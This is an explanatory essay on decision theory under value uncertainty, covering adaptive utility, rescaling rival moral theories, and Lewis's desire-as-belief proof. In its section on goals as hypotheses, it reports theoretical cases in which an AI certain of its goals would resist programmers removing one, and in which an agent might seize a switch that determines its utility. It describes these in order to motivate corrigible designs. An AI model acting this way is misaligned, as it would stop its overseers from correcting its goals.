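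One could object that suffering is a further effect of the meal, so abstaining is a means of preventing it. That objection is fair for prawns, and which description we use depends on how broadly we define "outcome". *Moral uncertainty*, an encyclopedia article Yudkowsky wrote with others, gives an example with no causal link. An agent assigns eating cake a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The cake tastes the same either way, and eating it today has no effect on what happened in 1963. The fact about the shooting changes only how much the agent values eating the cake.

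This has the same form as what economists call state-dependent utility, but they usually use it for a different reason. In Tsakas's example, money is worth more to the wife if her husband recovers, because she can then spend it with him. Her circumstances differ between the two states, whereas Ann's are the same whatever prawns feel. The claim here is also that the agent really does regard the fact as bearing on what is worth having, not merely that this is one of several descriptions that fit the same choices.

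If Ann reads the study and gives up prawns, her utility function stays the same, though her friends may say that her values have changed. She could have told them in advance that strong enough evidence would stop her, because giving up prawns in that event was already the best plan by her own standards. Someone else might expect to stop caring about animals next year, perhaps because she is moving in with people who laugh at the idea. Her utility function will change, and her present one gives her no reason to welcome that.

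### The cake and the sealed coin

Yudkowsky says that the cake agent will be motivated to look into political history, though it will never be absolutely sure what happened. Strictly, the agent gains from the answer only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose it thinks Oswald guilty with probability 0.9, so that cake has an expected utility of 8.2, and the alternative is a pie worth 9 in either case. It would choose the pie. If it could learn the truth first, it would switch to cake if Oswald was innocent, when cake is worth 10, and its expected utility would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1. Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.1 to it. If the alternative were a biscuit worth 5, it would choose the cake whether or not Oswald was guilty, so it would have no reason to investigate.

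Yudkowsky's *Meta-utility function* uses the term *meta-utility function* for any structure that combines several simple utility functions into a more complicated one, such as the rule "8 if Oswald did it, 10 if it was the other way around". The agent has no doubts about the rule. It is uncertain about its values only in the sense that it doesn't know what Oswald did, and so doesn't know which of the simpler functions the rule selects. It is harder to say whether the fact that selects the function could be goodness itself. The case where the answer follows from a calculation rather than an observation is also harder.

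An agent whose utility function depends on an uncertain fact behaves differently from one with a single, certain utility function only if it thinks it could learn about the fact. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a fair quantum coin lands inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box. The agent has one utility function if the coin came up heads and another if it came up tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out which, it will behave from then on as if its utility function were the average of the two. If a prawn dinner is worth 2 on heads and −10 on tails, its expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4. Since the agent expects no evidence to change the probability from one half, it uses −4 in every plan. It therefore makes the same plans as an agent that is certain a prawn dinner is worth −4.

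It is less clear whether the first agent is still uncertain about its values. It still believes that the coin landed one way or the other but doesn't know which. If it came to think that the fragments of the box preserved some trace of the result, it would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to have them examined, since it would then have an even chance of a dinner worth 2. The agent with the fixed dislike would give up nothing. However, an ideal Bayesian agent that had assigned probability zero to any such trace could not come to think this by conditioning on evidence, so the two agents would never behave differently. A constructivist about belief, in the sense of Elliott's paper, will say that there is then no difference between them. A realist can say that the first agent has a real doubt that no longer affects its behaviour. Yudkowsky's wording favours neither view, because the article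 requires only that a conceivable observation could resolve the doubt "in order to function as uncertainty".

The coin example has an uncomfortable consequence for Ann and Ben if no observation could bear on whether prawns suffer, as someone very sceptical about other minds might hold. Ann would then always behave as if she valued a prawn dinner at 1.4, and Ben as if he valued it at −2.8. Evidence could never lead them to choose the same dinner, and an observer could not distinguish them from two people with different fixed values. So the claim that they disagree about a fact matters in practice only to the extent that something can count as evidence about whether prawns suffer. That evidence need not be conclusive. The results in the imaginary study were enough, even though they were only four times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other.

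### Finding out what one likes

Economists and statisticians came to a similar structure by thinking about shoppers. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot turned this thought into a theory in the 1970s and called it *adaptive utility*. The decision maker has several candidate utility functions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ, and a probability for each value. She ranks her options by the average

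Σ P(θ) × u(*d* | θ)

where u(*d* | θ) is the utility of decision *d* if θ is the true value, and she updates P(θ) by Bayes' theorem as she goes. Houlding calls θ her "state of mind". It stands for her true preferences, which she can discover but not choose.

For a single decision the theory adds nothing, because an agent unsure of her utilities does what an ordinary agent with the averaged utilities would do. It matters when she has several decisions to make. Houlding's example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has often eaten apples and never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her and a banana is equally likely to be worth 9 or nothing. For one lunch she should buy the apple, since the banana's expected utility is only 4.5. Over two lunches, two apples are worth 10, while a banana on the first day, followed by whichever fruit she then knows to be better, has an expected utility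 of 4.5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.5. She should therefore try the banana first, although she expects to enjoy it less than an apple. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe such exploration in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* as an investment that yields information.

Houlding works through a case in which a manager has an unreliable machine and three opportunities to replace it, but isn't sure how much its unreliability bothers her. If she treats her current best guess about her preferences as final, she should replace the machine at once, for a total utility of −1.5. If she allows for learning, she should keep the machine for one period, see whether living with it is better or worse than she expected, and then decide, for a total utility of −1.42.

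Houlding also offers test drives as evidence that people are unsure of their preferences, since a buyer who already knew how much she liked a car would have no reason to drive it first. But she may already know how much she values good handling and drive the car to find out how it handles, which is a fact about the car. The consumer research that Houlding reviews has the same ambiguity. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane studied three years of laundry detergent purchases in the United States and found that a model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them described behaviour slightly better than one in which they maximise immediate utility. But the shoppers in their model are uncertain about the brands' attributes, such as how well a detergent prevents fading, so the result supports the idea that people try products partly to learn about them, but doesn't show that they are learning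 about their own values.

Houlding thinks Cyert and DeGroot tried to explain too much with adaptive utility. They suggested that it could account for Allais's paradox, the inconsistent choices that Savage himself made in Paris. But that would require people to learn something about their preferences merely from hearing which lotteries are on offer. Cyert and DeGroot also attributed fads to consumers revising their beliefs about what they like, but Houlding finds it more likely that the consumers' actual tastes change.

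Ann and Ben are uncertain about their utilities in the same formal sense as the woman at the fruit stall, but only they have a common question to argue about. Whether prawns can suffer has one answer for everybody, so if Ann finds it out, Ben can use the result. Whether a banana is worth 9 or nothing to the woman is a fact about her. Another customer may find the opposite about himself, and neither will be mistaken.

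The usefulness of information about your values can also depend on what you know about the world, and vice versa. In an example adapted from Houlding, one of two closed boxes holds an apple and the other a banana, and you may take one box. You are sure that one fruit is worth 1 to you and the other nothing, but you have no idea which. Learning only what each box holds doesn't help, because you still don't know which fruit you prefer. Learning only which fruit you prefer doesn't help either, because you don't know which box it is in. Learning both raises your expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

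Doubt about one's values can also make ordinary facts more useful, as an example from Houlding shows. Suppose you are nearly sure that you like the two fruits equally. Knowing what is in the boxes is then almost useless. If you come to suspect that you strongly prefer bananas, you are less certain about your preferences, and knowing what is in the boxes becomes more useful.

### Goals as hypotheses

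An agent may also be uncertain about someone else's utility function. Boutilier (2003) considers computer systems that make decisions for a user without knowing exactly what the user wants. Such a system can put a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions and choose the option with the highest *expected expected utility*. The system takes one expectation over what might happen and another over what the user might care about.

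Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had proposed something similar for the goals of an AI itself. The proposal calls goals that an agent does not derive from any other goal "supergoals". If an AI has three of them and is certain that they are correct, it has a reason to stop its programmers from removing one, since it predicts that its future self would then fulfil only two of the three. Yudkowsky's remedy is to make the content of the supergoals a set of hypotheses about something outside the AI, namely what "friendliness" really is. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the AI's current description of friendliness, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, then the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being friendly. (This ignores the possibility that a plan turns out friendly by luck although the description was wrong.)

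In most choices the second 90 per cent cancels out because it applies equally to every plan. It doesn't cancel when a plan would cut the AI off from further evidence about friendliness, since an AI that can still learn may get the remaining 10 per cent right. The programmers' statements are one source of such evidence. In one worked example, the AI starts out 90 per cent confident that something is friendly. It expects the programmers to call a friendly thing unfriendly once in 10,000 cases, and an unfriendly thing unfriendly nine times out of ten. If they call it unfriendly, the AI's probability that it is unfriendly rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If they stay silent, the AI's confidence that it is friendly rises to about 95 per cent, because the programmers are somewhat more likely to comment on bad things than on good ones.

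The same work warns that a system with "probabilities" attached to its goals can be formally identical to one that just has goals of different strengths, which various events adjust. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." This warning applies well beyond AI. Suppose one agent is 90 per cent sure its only goal should be to protect prawns and 10 per cent sure it should be to feed people, while another cares about both, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If their utilities are on the same scales, they will choose the same dinners from the same options. But only the first would give something up to learn which goal is correct, because the second has no uncertainty to resolve. The probabilities of the agent with the sealed coin are in effect weights too.

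The numbers work as probabilities only if the events that change them are evidence of something the agent cannot bring about by arranging those events. Ann cannot make prawns unable to feel by avoiding the study. By contrast, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a meta-utility function is an agent whose utility function depends on whether a switch is pressed. That agent may do best by taking control of the switch. Armstrong (2015), discussing artificial agents that acquire their values during development, remarks in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values is "quite distinct from learning facts". For Ann, learning the fact also settles what she values, but only because her values already specify which fact matters and she has no control over it.

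### Putting rival utilities on one scale

Whether the agent with the switch gains by pressing it depends on how its two utility functions compare, but the functions alone don't determine that comparison. Each has an arbitrary zero and unit, and changing either is called a *positive affine transformation*. When an agent averages two functions and its actions don't affect which one is correct, changing a function's unit can change the agent's choice, but moving its zero can't, because that raises or lowers every option equally.

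Houlding's illustration uses two options, which can again be an apple and a banana. In one state of mind, an apple is worth 2 and a banana 4. In the other, an apple is worth 1 and a banana nothing. If the two states of mind are equally likely, the apple averages 1.5 and the banana 2, so the agent chooses the banana. Multiplying the second utility function by 3 doesn't change the preferences it represents, including those between gambles. But it raises the apple's average to 2.5 and leaves the banana's at 2, so the agent now chooses the apple. The rescaling in the previous section didn't affect an agent's choices because a change in its probabilities compensated for each change in its utilities, whereas here the probabilities stay fixed.

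According to Houlding, Boutilier's solution is to assume that every candidate utility function has the same best and worst possible outcomes, and that each of those two outcomes has the same utility under every function. Houlding objects that this excludes the cases the theory was meant for, since someone who doesn't know whether she prefers apples or bananas may not know which option is best. Even if she knows both the best and the worst outcome, she may want to allow for caring more about the difference between them in one state of mind than in the other.

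In Houlding's alternative, a person compares combinations of an outcome and a state of mind. Suppose a patient doesn't know whether a fast recovery matters to her above everything or only as much as mild side effects. She assigns 1 to the best result under the first state of mind and 0 to the worst. She then decides what chance of that best result, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as having the best result under the *second* state of mind. If her answer is 0.7, and her answer to the same question about the worst result is 0.2, the second function runs from 0.2 to 0.7. Two questions for each function are enough. But no one can offer her these gambles, because she can't choose her state of mind. Houlding also concedes that if she could answer such questions about every outcome, there would be much less reason to treat her preferences as unknown.

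The problem is most severe for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because the theories may have no common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people who have less of it. Under both, saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one. But if we match up the theories by the value of saving one person, the exchange rate between their units depends on whom we save. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and the prioritarian takes the square root of years lived. For a person aged 16, the drug adds 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a person aged 64, it adds 9 utilitarian units and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units,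 so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

Several philosophers have proposed to set a common scale by some statistical property of each theory's valuations. Ted Lockhart's version stretches or shrinks each theory until the distance between its best and worst options is the same. An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows what this does for someone who gives equal credence to two theories:

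| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Theory 2, rescaled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

With the original numbers, option C ranks first by a small margin because the second theory's numbers happen to be larger. When both theories are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, B ranks first by a wide margin and is nearly the best option under each theory.

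Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli both objected that it is arbitrary to equalise the distance between the best and worst options, Sen when writing about comparing different people's utilities and Sepielli when writing about moral theories. We could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best, or from the worst to the average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add a case in which Lockhart's rule goes badly wrong. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony up to saving ten billion lives. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and makes few other distinctions. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, one lie on the second theory is as bad as going from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom.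 Under the rule, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only a millionth of one per cent.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours equalising the variance of each theory, the average squared distance of its options' values from their mean. A theory that sorts nearly everything into "permitted" and "forbidden" has a large variance for its range, so this rule scales it down. Rules based on the average option do worse. If a theory rates most options as nearly the best possible and a few as dreadful, the distance between its average and its best is short, and equalising that distance magnifies its other differences in value. The argument for the variance rule is that theories we cannot compare should have "equal say", in proportion to our credence in them. The paper derives the rule from two formal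 versions of this principle, but endorses it only tentatively because other rules also follow from one version or the other under slightly different assumptions.

Any such rule also needs a set of options over which to take the range or the variance. If we use only the options in the choice at hand, the same article proves that the agent can end up choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we use every choice the agent might ever face, we have to assign a probability to each one, and the result depends on those probabilities.

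These rules should not be applied to cases like Ann and Ben's. Applied to their dinner alone, any of them would make the difference between eating and abstaining equally large whether or not prawns can suffer. Eating would be worth 1 if prawns cannot suffer and −1 if they can, so Ben, who puts the chance that they can at 40 per cent, would order the prawns. The rule would ignore the view he shares with Ann that causing suffering is five times as bad as a good dinner is good. Sepielli argues more generally that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts this wherever theories can really be compared, and reserves equal weight for cases where they cannot. Even then, whoever picks the rule decides how much of one good to give up for another, and evidence about the world does not settle that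 choice.

So two people can have the same probabilities, and the same preferences once the fact is known, and still choose differently while it is uncertain. Suppose a third diner shares Ben's probability of 0.4 but has a utility of −1.25 for eating prawns that suffer. His expected utility from eating them is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1.25) = 0.7, so he eats. His values differ from Ben's in how much weight he gives a possible wrong against a likely pleasure, but they would order the same dinner if they learned for certain whether prawns can suffer.

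## Lewis's argument that desire cannot follow belief about the good

A zoologist might settle Ann's doubts about prawns. Carol is certain that prawns suffer but isn't sure whether it is wrong to eat them. She thinks the probability that it is wrong is 0.05, and she values the meal at 2 if it is all right and at −10 if it is wrong. Her expected utility is therefore 1.4, the same as Ann's, so she orders the prawns too. If a utility function can depend on what is good or bad in this way, some differences in what people want are differences in what they believe to be good, which people can argue about.

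The philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to argue that desires cannot follow beliefs about the good in one simple way. He was defending a view he took from David Hume, that people act to serve their desires in the light of their beliefs, and that no belief rationally requires a desire. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) describes a case that seems to count against Hume. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, an affable and fair-minded old friend of yours, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that you had desires on both sides, a "warm" desire to have Neiss as a colleague and a "cold" desire to have the best candidate, and that cold desires also move people.

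This leaves open where the cold desire comes from. An anti-Humean can say that the desire comes with the belief, because a rational person wants Meane to get the job exactly as much as she believes it would be good.

### The thesis and the proof

Lewis stated this idea in the terms of Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's utility is also called its desirability. Write A° for the proposition that A is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* holds that

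U(A) = P(A°)

for every proposition A and every rational agent, whatever the agent's probabilities. Desirabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 so that probabilities can match them, and A is simply either good or not. If you are 70 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good, then hiring Meane has a desirability of 0.7 for you. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, stress, the thesis also fixes A° once and for all, so that it is the same proposition for every agent and at every time.

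The shorter of Lewis's two proofs comes from *Desire as belief II* (2009), which first appeared in 1996.

1. The thesis must hold both before and after the agent learns that A is true. So the desirability of A is P(A°) beforehand and P(A° | A) afterwards.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Later writers call this assumption *Invariance*.
3. Therefore P(A° | A) = P(A°), which means that A and A° are independent.
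4. Even if they start out independent, some evidence will make them dependent. One such piece of evidence is "A or A°", the news that at least one of them is true.

Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane. Suppose you give A and A° a probability of 0.5 each and regard them as independent. There are four possibilities, each with a probability of 1/4. A colleague who knows the truth about both tells you only that at least one is true. That rules out the possibility that both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The last column of the table shows what happens if the colleague instead says that A and A° are not both true. Bradley and List (2009) use this evidence in their version of the proof in *Desire-as-belief revisited*.

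| Possibility | At first | After "A or A°" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A° | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A but not A° | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A° but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Probability of A°** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Probability of A° given A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

According to the thesis, after you hear "A or A°", your desire for the department to hire Meane should have degree 2/3. If you then learn that it has hired Meane, the degree should fall to 1/2, which contradicts the second step.

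Weakening the thesis doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that the proof also works against versions in which desire only roughly equals belief, or is proportional to it, because evidence can make the two numbers differ widely in either direction. An agent could escape the proof by not updating by conditioning, but Lewis thought it better to give up the thesis. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, also relies on Invariance and argues that only agents without doubts or without preferences can satisfy the thesis.

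### Making the belief conditional

The last column of the table suggests that the thesis uses the wrong probability. After hearing "not both", you are certain that if the department hires Meane, the hire will not be good. Yet under the thesis, you must want the hire to degree 1/3, because there is a possibility in which hiring Meane would have been good but doesn't happen. The conditional probability, 0, is surely a better guide to whether you should hope for the hire.

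Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a thesis with this result:

U(A) = P(A° | A)

Lewis's proof does not apply to it, because a probability that is already conditional on A stays the same when the agent learns A, and so desirability does too. In the example, desirability is 1/2 at first, 1/2 after the agent learns "A or A°", and 0 after the agent learns "not both". In each case, learning that the department has hired Meane leaves desirability the same.

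Lewis accepted that this version is consistent, but thought it amounted to a different view, which he called *desire by necessity*. A possible world specified in every detail includes what is good in it, so given that this world is the actual one, the proposition that it is good has a probability of either 1 or 0. Let G be the set of worlds for which it is 1. Since the desirability of A is an average over the worlds in which A is true, Price's formula becomes U(A) = P(G | A). An agent that satisfies it is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with a utility of 1 in the worlds in G and 0 in all others. As Campbell (2017) reconstructs his reply in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis thought desire by necessity was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism because it requires all rational people to have the same ultimate aim.

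Campbell answers that G may differ from one agent to another. Each agent's desires would then follow from that agent's beliefs, but two agents with the same beliefs could still want different things. This is consistent but does little to help the anti-Humean, because for any agent whose utilities are all 0 or 1, we can simply call the worlds with utility 1 "good". The formula then redescribes the agent's utility function without constraining it.

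Campbell also attacks the original proof. He argues that if the thesis were true, P(A°) would have to equal P(G | A), so Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as separate propositions that might be independent. But it is doubtful that any fixed proposition's probability could always equal a conditional probability. Evidence can change how much probability lies outside A, or how it is spread there, and so change P(A°) without changing any probability conditional on A. Lewis published results of this kind about "if" sentences in 1976. Campbell replies that those results are controversial, and that an argument relying on them would differ from the one Lewis gave. This is a fair criticism of Lewis's proof, but it does little to defend the thesis.

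### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, refute the simple thesis without using Invariance. In their example, two of your friends have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone helps them. You are almost certain that it would be good to save each one, so by the thesis each rescue has a desirability close to 1. But you would find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one, in the sense that you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Saving both would then need a desirability close to 2, which is impossible if desirability is a probability. To have this preference under the thesis, you could be no more than about 50 per cent confident that it would be good to save any particular friend. With six friends in the water, the limit would be about one in six.

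The simple thesis fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that rational people desire things in proportion to their expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

U(A) = Σ *i* × P(Gᵢ | A)

Suppose a world in which you save one friend is good to degree 1 and a world in which you save both is good to degree 2. You can then be nearly certain of both judgements and still want the second outcome twice as much. Carol's calculation has the same form. If she eats the prawns, the world has a 0.95 probability of being good to degree 2 and a 0.05 probability of being good to degree −10.

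Broome recommends the formula to both Humeans and anti-Humeans, who can use it while disagreeing about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's definition of desirability once we group worlds by utility. So the formula is hard to reject, but it also fits every utility function, including that of someone who regards cruelty as good.

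Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that this thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. The formula by itself only expresses an expected utility, so any conflict must come from what the other conditions add.

### Does learning that something is true change its desirability?

Lewis defended Invariance by considering fully specified worlds. Suppose that pain were the only good thing and that we were all about to suffer everlasting agony. Lewis says he values this case highly, although he gives it a negligible probability, because the goodness of pain is part of the case. His own opinion that pain is not good does not affect that value. If the value of every world is fixed in this way, learning A cannot change the desirability of A, because it does not change the relative probabilities of the worlds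 where A is true.

Bradley and Stefánsson object that Invariance contradicts the theory that Lewis was using. Jeffrey gave a desirability of 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true, since hearing it is no news. "A or not A" is such a proposition, so

P(A) × U(A) + P(not A) × U(not A) = 0

As A becomes certain, the second term disappears and U(A) has to approach 0. Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better for you than dying. If survival and death each have a probability of 0.5, survival has a desirability of 50 and death of −50. If you are 99 per cent sure to survive, the desirabilities are 1 and −99. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, or how much you would pay to make something true, since you would pay nothing to bring about what you know has already happened.

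The dispute is partly about what to call desirability. In both cases survival is 100 units better than death, and only the zero point has moved. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the ranking of worlds can stay the same throughout. If we instead keep each world's utility fixed and let the utility of "A or not A" vary, Invariance holds and Lewis's proof works. Jeffrey himself seems to have wanted both approaches, since *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, by Stefánsson, lists him among those who assumed Invariance or something very close to it.

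Giving up Invariance for Jeffrey's reason does not rescue the simple thesis either. If everything you learn takes on the same neutral value once you learn it, then on learning that your friend survived, you must be as confident that this was good as you would have been that your friend's drowning was good, had you learned of that instead. Nobody should accept this if "good" keeps its meaning. Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is to let the content of propositions like "the world is good to degree 5" change as the agent learns.

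Another way to reject Invariance is to adopt causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely the act is to cause them, rather than by how likely they are given that someone has performed it. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest this in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), where they also prove a stronger version of Lewis's result. But the friends in the water are also a problem for the causal version, since saving both is still about twice as good as saving one.

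### Letting the meaning of "good" vary

Hájek and Pettit avoid the proof by reversing the order of two phrases in the thesis. In Lewis's version, there is a single proposition A° whose probability equals the desirability of A for every agent. In theirs, for every agent in every state of mind, there is such a proposition, but it need not be the same each time. New evidence that changes your probabilities can also change which proposition "A is good" expresses, so the proof fails because it requires that proposition to stay the same.

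Lewis anticipated this and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". The hiring example shows why the victory is easy. After the colleague says "A or A°", three equally likely possibilities remain, so every proposition about them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If hiring Meane still has a desirability of 1/2, none of these propositions matches it. Now suppose that someone is about to toss a fair coin. "The coin will land heads" has a probability of 1/2, and the bare thesis allows it to serve as the proposition that hiring Meane would be good.

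The proposal therefore needs an independent account of what "good" or "right" means, and Hájek and Pettit offer several. One is that "A is good" means "I approve of A", so it expresses something different for each speaker. They also consider theories on which the right option for you is the one with the highest expected goodness by your own probabilities. This makes rightness depend on your state of mind, but it does not produce the equality that the thesis requires. If you know your own probabilities and can do the arithmetic, you are certain which option is right. You then give the second-best option zero probability of being right, though you may want it almost as much as the best.

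Any such account also makes disagreement harder to explain. If I say I approve of something and you say you don't, we may both be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them a reason to keep talking. This reply is sensible, but it depends on people really being similar in that respect.

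### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List keep both the thesis and Invariance by restricting what the agent can learn. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and apply the thesis only to factual propositions. The agent's beliefs about what is good must be independent of its beliefs about the facts. As long as it learns only facts, A and A° stay independent, and desire can equal belief without contradiction. The colleague's hint violates this restriction because "A or A°" mixes a fact with a value.

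Such agents are possible, but unlike most people, they could never learn anything about what is good from the facts. If you trust the department's judgement, learning that it has chosen Meane should make you more confident that hiring Meane is good. Bradley and List allow for this and say that Invariance then loses its appeal, since it is no surprise if learning A changes how you evaluate A. On their account, nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims: that desire for A always equals belief that A is good, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A and A° are sometimes correlated. Humeans reject the first, and defenders of desire-as-belief can reject either of the others. Price's formula allows for your trust in the department without giving up Invariance. It already includes the evidence that hiring Meane would give you about whether the hiring is good, so you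 have nothing to revise when the news arrives.

Carol can learn about right and wrong from facts or from mixed evidence. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to eat the prawns or not, independently of whether eating them is wrong. If someone reliable tells her "either you will eat them or it is wrong to eat them", her probability that it is wrong rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. But her probability that it is wrong given that she eats them is still 5 per cent, so the desirability of eating them is still 1.4. Carol assigns utilities to fully specified worlds, which include whether eating prawns is wrong, and Lewis's proof allows this. It rules out only a fixed proposition whose unconditional probability always equals the desirability of eating them. If another diner has Carol's utilities but thinks there is a 40 per cent probability that eating the prawns is wrong, he will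 refuse them. Provided that he and Carol mean the same thing by "wrong", they differ only in what they believe.

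## Utility functions defined by a calculation that can only be approximated

A *computation-defined utility* is a utility function specified by a calculation whose result the agent does not yet know and may only be able to estimate. Suppose Carol's standard of right and wrong is a rule that takes a great deal of arithmetic to apply, and she has done only part of it. She could know every fact about prawns and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat them, because she doesn't know the result of the calculation.

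Her doubt is a case of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin. But if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, you can find the answer by thinking for long enough, without observing anything new.

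### Why the ideal agent has no such doubts

Savage noticed that the ideal Bayesian agent already knows such digits. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It would be just as sure of the result of Carol's sum.

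The usual argument for coherent probabilities sets the same impossible standard. The argument is that a rational agent should never accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is bound to lose. Suppose you would pay 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is even. Anyone who has calculated that the digit is odd can sell you the ticket for a certain profit. So to be safe from Dutch books, you would have to know every logical fact that any bookmaker might know.

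The theory can't be repaired in general by treating each possible result of the calculation as a possible world and ruling out worlds as proofs come in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that no probability function a computer could calculate is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory of arithmetic. A computable agent therefore starts with no correct hypothesis, and as it learns more mathematics its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling. Demski and Garrabrant allow that the method can work on a narrow subject with a carefully chosen prior.

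### Two people and a million cases

Suppose Carol's rule permits an act if fewer than half of the cases on a list of a million involve harm above a certain threshold. The list describes each case fully enough for her to work out the harm, but each one takes her a minute, so the whole list would take nearly two years without sleep. In fact, 48 per cent of the cases are over the threshold, so the rule permits the act.

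Carol checks 100 cases at random and calls the act permitted if fewer than 50 of them are harmful. Dan has the same rule and does the same with his own random sample. On average a sample will contain 48 harmful cases, but it will typically be off by about 5, so each of them has a 38 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict. The chance that one of them is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47 per cent. Larger samples reduce it:

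| Cases each person checks | One person's verdict is wrong | The two verdicts are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

Suppose that Carol finds 46 harmful cases and Dan finds 53. If they both began by treating every possible share as equally likely, Carol should be 79 per cent sure that the act is permitted, and Dan 28 per cent sure. Suppose also that the act is worth 1 if it is permitted and −3 if it is not, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The act's expected utility is 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × (−3) = 0.16 for Carol and 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × (−3) = −1.88 for Dan, so Carol goes ahead and Dan refuses.

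They have the same utility function, the same list of cases and the same evidence about the world. Under the simple model, this would therefore count as a difference in values, but they differ only because each has done a different part of a calculation that neither has finished. They can resolve the difference by sharing their results. If their samples don't overlap, they have found 99 harmful cases out of 200 between them, and each should be about 56 per cent sure that the act is permitted. That isn't sure enough for either of them to risk a loss of 3, so both now refrain, although the act is permitted. They will probably have to check many more cases before they both reach the right answer.

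Random sampling makes this example unusually easy, because any part of the list is a fair guide to the whole. In many calculations, no part is. One of Yudkowsky's illustrations is a machine with only six internal states that runs for about 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps before it stops. Each step depends on the one before, so you would learn very little about the last steps by watching the first ten thousand. Someone trying to predict such a machine has to look for patterns in how it works, and may be wrong about them.

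### Morality as a fixed question

Yudkowsky has proposed that moral judgement works this way. On his view, people carry a compact specification of what matters, but working out what it implies about particular acts takes a long time. Someone can therefore have everything needed to answer a moral question without yet knowing the answer.

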